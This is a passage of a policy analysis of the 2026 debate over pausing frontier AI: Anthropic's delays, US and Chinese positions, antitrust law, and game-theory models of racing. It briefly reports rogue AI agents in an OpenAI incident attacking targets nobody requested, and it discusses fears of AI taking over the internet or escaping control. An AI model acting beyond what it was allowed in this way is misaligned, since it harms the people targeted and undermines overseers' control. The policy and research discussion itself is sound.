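Critics wanted the companies to do more. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused them of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the halts a good first step, but he told Nolan in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

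### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic announced its longest delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry slowdown in September. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend).

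Unlike the summer halts, the delay did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company also had new shareholders to consider, because it had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In August, Heath (2026) had suggested in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that investors would have reacted strongly to OpenAI's halt if OpenAI had been a listed company.

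The second step was an experimental waiting period. After Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier," it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small start toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The two-week wait should slow research only modestly, because researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. If a company finished a model covered by the rule every three months, it would be without its newest assistant about 15% of the time. The wait would slow research more if new models became much better research assistants than old ones, or arrived more often, and a company in a close race would then be more tempted to drop the rule.

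Amodei did not think Anthropic should stop altogether. He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He also said the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

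He argues for staying near the front because he believes a successful company with good safety practices can induce competitors to adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top." Part of the pressure comes from job candidates, who tell the companies they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. He acknowledges that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

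Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was a bad tradeoff. He argued that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race, and he considered the safety practices it wants them to copy "woefully inadequate."

Others doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders could not independently check either possibility. If competitors cannot tell a delay that sets a company back from an ordinary gap between projects, the delay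 gives them little reason to slow down themselves.

### How long a pause a short lead can pay for

Amodei defended the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer. These are upper estimates of the lead lost, since Anthropic's other work continues.

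The pauses of 2026 fit the idea that a company with a short lead can accept only a short pause. The halts of known length lasted from two weeks to a little over a month, and the longest announced delay was set at a minimum of six weeks. No company proposed the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. Anthropic's written policy explicitly links delay to the lead, since the first of its two commitments to delay expires when the lead ends.

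RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the same LessWrong post, used a calculation to argue against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By its own estimate, stopping for good would then lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

A short delay can still pass this test. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, halfway between 80% and 60%. If a delay raised the chance of success with Anthropic's own system to 85%, its chance of finishing first could fall to 40% without reducing the overall chance, because 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% is also 70%. But if the delay raised the chance of success only to 81%, the chance of finishing first could fall no lower than about 48%. How long the leader can pause without making a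 good outcome less likely therefore depends on what it accomplishes during the pause as well as on the size of its lead.

How long a leader should pause also depends on how bad it is to come second. Amodei wrote that his Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence after losing first place, and could accept a pause somewhat longer than its lead. The argument for stopping only briefly is strongest if second place means having no influence, or if the company that takes the lead is much more careless.

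Rivals may slow down too. RogerDearnaley estimated that OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, neither company gained much on the other, and the two had something close to a short mutual pause without arranging one. They could not count on the same coincidence for a longer pause, so each would need some assurance that the other would stop at the same time and stay stopped.

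### The antitrust obstacle

American companies cannot simply give each other that assurance. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival developers agreed not to build better products for six months, they would be limiting what customers could buy. Customers who could prove financial losses might sue for three times the amount.

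A safety motive may not be enough to defend a pause agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that under the Sherman Act the association could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to a pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. A narrow agreement on testing or security standards might be easier to defend, because it would leave them free to compete.

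Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore raise no antitrust problem if each company decided independently. But the need to decide independently leaves each company guessing what the other will do next, and makes it risky for them to discuss how long both intend to wait, which is the one thing that would help.

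Competitors may also jointly ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition. In the July 2026 statement, AI company employees asked the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request within hours. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the field.

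Amodei's proposed legislation would block the training or release of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up. Such a rule would bind every developer in the United States without any agreement between them, but only the government can make it.

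## Washington's refusal to slow down in 2026

The United States government can impose a common rule that AI companies cannot safely negotiate among themselves. In September 2026, several of the companies' leaders asked for help slowing AI development. President Donald Trump refused, mainly because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

### What Amodei asked for

The request came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack during OpenAI's security incident that summer. He feared that in six to twelve months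 a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

He was asking for less than a pause. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." It meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that the work was done. His plan had three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
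2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight." He believed that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

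China limited how much of a slowdown Amodei would support. In *The Race to What?*, a critical essay on the proposal, Bauschard (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei had reasoned similarly in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, saying that a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of its lead for safety, while evenly matched rivals would have "no options." If the American lead is about eight months, as the Council on Foreign Relations estimates, the same fraction would be two months.

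Amodei therefore wanted the United States to have a longer lead, so that it would have more room to slow down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Amodei predicted that these measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years."

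His rivals were unusually supportive. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk agreed too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, also agreed. Many of their researchers had already taken this position in the July statement. A few days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory understood alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed.

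### Trump's answer

Trump replied on September 13 at his resort in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins." He conceded that "we can put guardrails," but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen."

Trump made two claims that support the refusal, that the prize is too large for the leader to risk and that the danger is not real. Over the next two days he emphasized the second. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that he called the warnings "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

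David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected that AI companies' calls to slow down were an attempt at "regulatory capture," in which established companies seek rules that newer rivals will struggle to meet. He also pointed out that an AI company could face enormous legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack, so its wish to slow down might not be selfless. He said that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

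Sacks was right that nothing prevents a worried company from stopping. But if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would keep going, just as China would if the United States stopped alone. The administration relied on that reasoning about China when it refused to slow the country down. Someone who accepts the reasoning for a country can't easily reject it for a company, unless they think a company's loss of its lead matters only to that company.

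Washington was willing to stop AI companies in some cases. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. It used export control law, since Congress had passed no law on AI safety. The ban applied only to those two models, and Anthropic could keep developing new ones. In the fall the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Amodei describes it, advocated industry-wide steps similar to the outside evaluators in his plan. The Trump administration thus moved some way toward the first part of that plan but rejected the slowdown.

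Drawing the line between safety checks and a pause is defensible, because safety checks set a leader back much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain." A halt to training has a much larger effect, so advocates of a pause need a different argument.

### Does a lead make a pause affordable or pointless?

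Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, held summits in May and September 2026. Around the time of the first, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead in AI and could therefore hold talks with China about it. On September 26, after Xi's state visit to the United States, Trump drew the opposite conclusion from that lead, arguing that a country that is ahead should not open up to its rival.

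Bessent valued the lead as much as Trump did. In September he said that keeping it was critical, and Amodei's essay cites him on the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. But Bessent saw the lead as a source of bargaining power, since a country that is ahead can make a small concession without falling behind and can hope to shape the rules, whereas Trump thought contact with China could only diminish it.

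The leader's calculation at the beginning of this report first used invented figures in which a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. On those figures, a leader with a 70% chance of winning could accept a pause that lowered this chance by up to 18 percentage points. A leader with a 90% chance could accept a loss of 21 points, so a bigger lead makes a pause slightly easier to accept, as Bessent's reasoning would suggest.

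A leader who believes a pause would not change the chance of catastrophe should refuse to give up even one point for it, whether far ahead or barely ahead. Trump's belief that the feared events "won't happen" is therefore enough to justify his refusal, and his remarks about the lead add little. Someone who agreed with him about China but accepted Amodei's estimate of the danger could reasonably support a mutual pause.

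His September 26 argument is stronger as an objection to inspection. Each side in a mutual pause needs some way to check the other, and inspectors may learn how the laboratories they visit work. The leader has more to reveal because its laboratories are more advanced. Strauss had a similar worry about Soviet espionage in 1957. If checking a pause sped up the spread of AI know-how to China, the United States could lose its lead even if both sides kept their word. But how much a check has to reveal depends on its design, and a rule against any opening at all would exclude discreet methods as well as intrusive ones.

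The argument from the lead is also suspect because it never permits a pause. A country that is ahead must not stop because it would lose its advantage, and a country that is behind must not stop because it has to catch up. If both countries reason this way, neither will ever stop, no matter how the race is going or how dangerous it becomes. Eisenhower started from the same premise as Trump but concluded that a country that is ahead should stop testing to freeze its advantage. That works if the halt also holds the rival back, which depends on the terms.

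During the September state visit, the two governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a confrontation. It does not slow anyone's research, and each government discloses only what it chooses, so even a leader who shared Trump's view of openness could accept it.

### A pause only if China joins

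In a post on X late on December 6, Amodei stated his own conditions for a pause. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that if a pause covered the whole world, including China, and could be verified, "we should do it" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He put the chances of getting such a pause at "very low" and the chances of keeping it in place for long even lower, but wrote that "we should try."

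Six days earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." The two statements are partly compatible. A pause that also bound China would meet his objection that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. His other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, count against a global pause as much as against an American one, but he had evidently decided that they did not outweigh the benefit of extra time. He still thought a global pause was close to infeasible.

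Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). In his view, advanced democracies would adopt controls at home and use security and export measures to hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds limits on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers to copy some of its abilities cheaply.

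The national rules Amodei has proposed go well beyond those Anthropic has imposed on itself. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the legislation he proposed in November would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. The same article says the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying to set up global oversight of AI safety, with Amodei's support. Burnham hopes to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

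Amodei thought a global pause could give researchers at least one or two more years to work on safety, about as much as he had hoped in September to gain from a slowdown. The slowdown's advantage is that it could begin without a treaty. But China's part in it depends on either American pressure or the Communist Party's own fears, and neither gives Washington an assurance it could check. If Chinese developers kept advancing faster than expected, the United States would have to speed up again or give up its lead.

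*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reverses Amodei's sequence. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

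He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so even if the United States used all of it to slow down, it would still need China's cooperation to make AI safe enough. If Amodei is right instead that a year or two would help greatly, a somewhat longer lead and good rules at home might nearly be enough.

Lifland's plan would also let Chinese developers use the months of negotiation to catch up before China had promised anything in return, which would give Chinese diplomats a reason to prolong the talks. His readiness to resume limits what the United States would lose, if American leaders can recognize stalling and restart quickly. Kennedy's government took almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing after the Soviets did, as long as the whole American lead in AI on the estimate above.

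### What Beijing has said

Beijing does not appear to have publicly proposed or backed a halt to AI development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to stay under human control, but it also defended every country's equal right to develop AI and objected to blocs that hold others back. China's replies to Amodei follow the same pattern.

China's first replies, on September 14, were hostile. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI," in remarks Stan quotes from the state-run *Global Times*. The foreign ministry dismissed his warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The essay had asked for both China's cooperation and tighter limits on its chips.

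China's reply to his December statement was milder. On December 8, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that governments must find the right level of regulation and improve their measures promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control." She called for a global framework "based on broad consensus," and the ministry said it wanted "genuine multilateralism." She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Her answer at least shows that Beijing is willing to name loss of control as a danger, which Trump was not. But a framework that needs broad consensus would take a long time to negotiate, and China could keep developing AI in the meantime.

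Chinese analysts have been more direct about their suspicions. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* report reprinted by People's Daily, the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's position contradictory. Xiang said that Amodei admits pacing AI will require cooperation with China, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. In the United States, Sacks had made nearly the same accusation.

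Amodei's position is consistent if the restrictions are a fallback in case talks fail. A government can negotiate with a rival while competing with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But the offer looks bad from Beijing, because China would have to stop or slow down while it was behind, and American policy aimed to widen the gap. A follower that expects to catch up, as China apparently does, has little reason to accept.

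State media chose to print these views, so they are better evidence of Beijing's public line than of what its leaders privately believe. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, was less dismissive than the others. He said that AI companies exaggerate the power of their technology to raise their own importance and value, but he also warned that people should take the technology's long-term risks seriously.

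Many scholars of Chinese foreign policy think Beijing distrusts arms control because it sees it as a way for the stronger side to keep its advantage. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, China called the treaty a fraud intended to protect their monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb the following year. When Washington wanted China to join nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, a Chinese official replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

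But China has also accepted a halt while behind. In 1996 it stopped nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though it had conducted only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. It first finished the test series it was working on, and by then it had weapons that could deter an attack. This suggests that China may agree to stop in second place once that position is safe. Neither side can yet be confident that second place in AI would be safe.

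### What it means to lead

The case for refusing a slowdown depends on the lead being very valuable. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks warnings about a Chinese lead leave out several steps in the argument.

"Leading" can refer to the best models' test scores, cyberattack or cyberdefense, robotics, manufacturing, or how widely businesses and public offices use AI. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard would count an advantage as important only if it changed what one side could do to the other. The gap would be serious if China could use AI to break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, but not if one country's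 models merely ranked slightly higher.

This argument can support either side of the debate over a pause. If a lead in models matters less than people assume, the United States would lose less by pausing and letting its lead shrink. But if China were better at building robots or at putting existing AI to work, it could keep gaining there during a pause, while the United States gave up progress in its strongest field. In 1958, Quarles made a similar point about Soviet missiles.

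The leading country also has to turn its lead in models into power. Amodei gives the example of China, which he says could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that a better model does not produce drones by itself. The country still has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished weapons to the battlefield. Those steps take years, so a rival a few months behind in software would have time to respond.

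Supporters of the race can answer that some uses of AI need very few of these steps. A cyberattack, for example, runs on existing computers. AI that improves AI could also turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before the follower catches up, and Amodei believes that this acceleration has begun. A leader who expected this feedback loop to decide the race soon would be reluctant to stop for even a few months. Anthropic argues, in an essay on how the rivalry might look in 2028, that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

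### Whether winning removes the danger

That answer makes the race more important, but it also makes winning less safe. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies. In his reading, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of governments when he discusses China. Losing control of the winning system would be worst in largely the same scenarios where a small lead brings decisive power.

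The best argument against a pause is that somebody will build these systems anyway, and it matters who does. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." If American developers are much more careful, an American victory could be safer than a Chinese one, though neither would be safe. But his essay gives reasons to doubt that the difference is large, since an incident at an American company prompted it and he acknowledged similar though less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

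Even if an American company finished first, Chinese laboratories could still build dangerous AI later. The United States would have to persuade, outcompete or coerce China into stopping, and China could anticipate this. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI of human-level generality, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A larger lead that gives Washington more room to be careful therefore also gives Beijing more reason to act early.

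Trump's refusal avoids these difficulties because he does not think AI will get out of control. If he is right, the winner keeps what it has won, and the main danger is that China wins. Amodei shares his fear of a Chinese victory but thinks the winner could also lose control of its AI, so he would accept a halt that truly bound both countries. They disagree about a mutual pause mostly because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

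## How dangerous must the race be before stopping pays?

Someone who began with Trump's view of the danger and moved gradually toward Amodei's would at some point start to favor a mutual pause. Several researchers have used game theory to find that point, and their answers conflict. Some conclude that rivals who understand the danger can stop even if inspections are imperfect, while others conclude that rational rivals will race no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. Much of the disagreement arises because only some of the models include the possibility that nobody builds the dangerous AI.

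An early model left little room for stopping to be worthwhile. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how many safety precautions to skip. In this model, the danger grows with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about one another, so openness could make a race more dangerous. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), every team's payoff is zero in a disaster, and a team's payoff is also zero if it loses to a bitter enough enemy. No team can therefore regard a catastrophe as worse than defeat by such an enemy. Later models drop that restriction.

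### If neither side builds it

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the simplest calculation. Each side gets 0 if neither builds superintelligence, 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses, and −D if there is a catastrophe. A party that builds alone gets 1 if it keeps control and −D if it does not, so building alone beats mutual restraint unless the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side does better to hold back if the other does too.

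How bad losing is does not affect this threshold, because a party that is sure its rival has stopped cannot lose. But it does affect how confident the party must be that its rival will stop. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −9 and has a 20% chance of happening. If losing is worth −1, the party should stop if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is worth −3, the required confidence rises to 62%.

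Katzke and Futerman also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they start from the premises of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the data centers, or steal the research and keep pace. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home.

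The argument depends heavily on the premise about survival, because a state that wants only to be safe gains little from dominating others and so has no reason to cheat a rival that has really stopped. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical example, an American government that fears a Chinese superintelligence more than losing control of its own would choose to stop if an agreement cut the chance of one being built in China from 20% to below 10%. Imperfect inspections could achieve that, and Katzke and Futerman argue that they could be far from perfect if racing is much worse than mutual restraint.

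In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rank the four outcomes in the same order, because they think cooperation would reduce both the danger from AI and the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage.

A state that values supremacy for its own sake is harder to satisfy with an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could help enforce AI agreements, sets the value of an agreement at 1 and the value of winning at no more than 1.5. If the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, a cheater would need about a 75% chance of winning. A simple calculation that values both losing and catastrophe at zero gives a similar figure, 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74%. But for a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, the study puts the value of winning between 2 and 10. By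 the same calculation, such a state would cheat if its chance of winning were above 56% at a value of 2, or above 11% at a value of 10.

### A prisoner's dilemma only while the danger is small

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes two games. Two equal countries each choose between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. The report defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The baseline pace is slower than a race, but it is not a pause, because one of the two countries is certain to build AGI.

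The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the harm from the danger, c, is less than 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 2.4, they are in a trust dilemma, in which a country should be careful when it thinks the probability that the other will be careful is above 2.4/c. That threshold is 60% if c is 4, and 10% if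 c is 24.

In Abraham and colleagues' formula, cooperation is worthwhile if the danger outweighs only a fraction of the difference between first and second place, always less than half. That is more favorable to cooperation than their summary, which compares the danger with the advantage of being first. However, under their assumptions, being careful alone is pointless, because a careful country suffers the full harm from its rival's recklessness even if it finishes first.

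Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also suggests that adding a danger that accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### How a shared catastrophe can drop out of the sum

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that even an enormous catastrophe would not restrain a race. In Tan's model, each of two equal rivals decides whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let V be its value to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

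- for deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for being second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a party compares them. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

With an 80% chance of safety, a catastrophe that costs 100 and an investment of 1, a party would rather be first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it should expect to lose by deploying unless the prize is worth more than 26.25. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to about 251. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region," and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

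The algebra is correct, but it compares being first only with being second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 if waiting caused no loss. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, suppose the prize is worth 10. Deploying first yields −13, being second yields −20, and an even chance of each yields −16.5. Both rivals would prefer 0, and neither would gain by deploying if it knew the other would not, so they face a trust dilemma inside Tan's suicide region. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is worth between 26.25 and 51.25, and a deadlock above that.

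Tan leaves out this possibility because Abraham and colleagues study countries before a race begins, whereas this model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Rivals may well think this way once they are racing. But an agreement is meant to change what each side expects of the other, so a model that holds those expectations fixed cannot show that an agreement would fail.

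Tan thinks reliable monitoring would help for a while. A party that knew its rival was years away from AGI could judge the danger without worrying about coming second. But near the end of the race, a party that learned through monitoring that it was about to lose might panic and rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information supports this concern. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise that the winner will give the loser a share of the prize. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100, the loser's share would have to be about 49% to keep both sides from deploying too early. Tan also considers making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice the cost of the catastrophe, but admits that nobody could afford it.

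### The claim that pausing is always irrational

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another online essay, argues that no rational party could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Its first argument is that the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can keep an agreement because they can punish cheating later. But superintelligence could end the contest for good, so a cheater who reached it would escape punishment. The essay adds that nobody could catch the cheater in time, because a secret program might look like ordinary safety research until it succeeded.

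However, an agreement can hold even if the contest will eventually end, as long as the chance of another round is high enough. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in every round before then. Suppose accelerating would beat caution by 1 if AGI arrived immediately. If each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, both countries will stay careful as long as caution earns 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 1 more per round. The problem the essay raises is therefore most serious when a party thinks it is close to winning.

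The essay's main argument uses minimax regret, a rule for people who cannot estimate probabilities. Regret is the difference between the outcome a party got and the best one it could have got, and the rule is to choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. The rule favors cheating on a pause because a party that cheats might get caught and suffer sanctions or a military strike, which is a limited loss compared with the enormous one it could suffer if it paused while its rival secretly built superintelligence.

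This comparison leaves out the catastrophe. A party would also have enormous regret if it raced, lost control and killed everyone when its rival would have kept the agreement. If losing to the rival counts as a loss of 100, getting caught as a loss of 5 and extinction as a loss of 200, the rule favors pausing. When a commenter raised this point, the essay's author accepted that the prize would then be a lottery, but replied that verification was still a problem. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than that pausing is irrational at every level of danger.

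### Adding a leader and a follower

The rivals in both Tan's model and the RAND model are equals, so neither can show whether the leader or the follower is harder to persuade. Roussel and colleagues include a gap between them. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a halt. Their model has five variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 between equals and has no upper limit.
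- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both sides, and can be greater than 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, concerns what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the more the result depends on luck.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a party that pauses and 0.85 for a party that races. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

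They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If P is a party's chance of winning, s its own safety level and s′ its rival's, it expects

P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

The first part is what the leader expects if it wins, and the second is what it expects if its rival wins. When both sides race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If one party races while the other pauses, the racing party's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

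Each party then has two thresholds for C. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A party joins a pause that its rival is keeping if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1

and it stops alone, while its rival races, if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the threshold for C is about 5.18Q − 1 for joining a mutual pause and 19.73Q − 1 for stopping alone. Between equals, Q is 0.5, so each side's thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Losing is worth 0, so a C of 1.59 means catastrophe is 1.59 times as far below losing as winning is above it. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning, and the thresholds move far apart.

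| Setting | Leader joins | Leader stops alone | Follower joins | Follower stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
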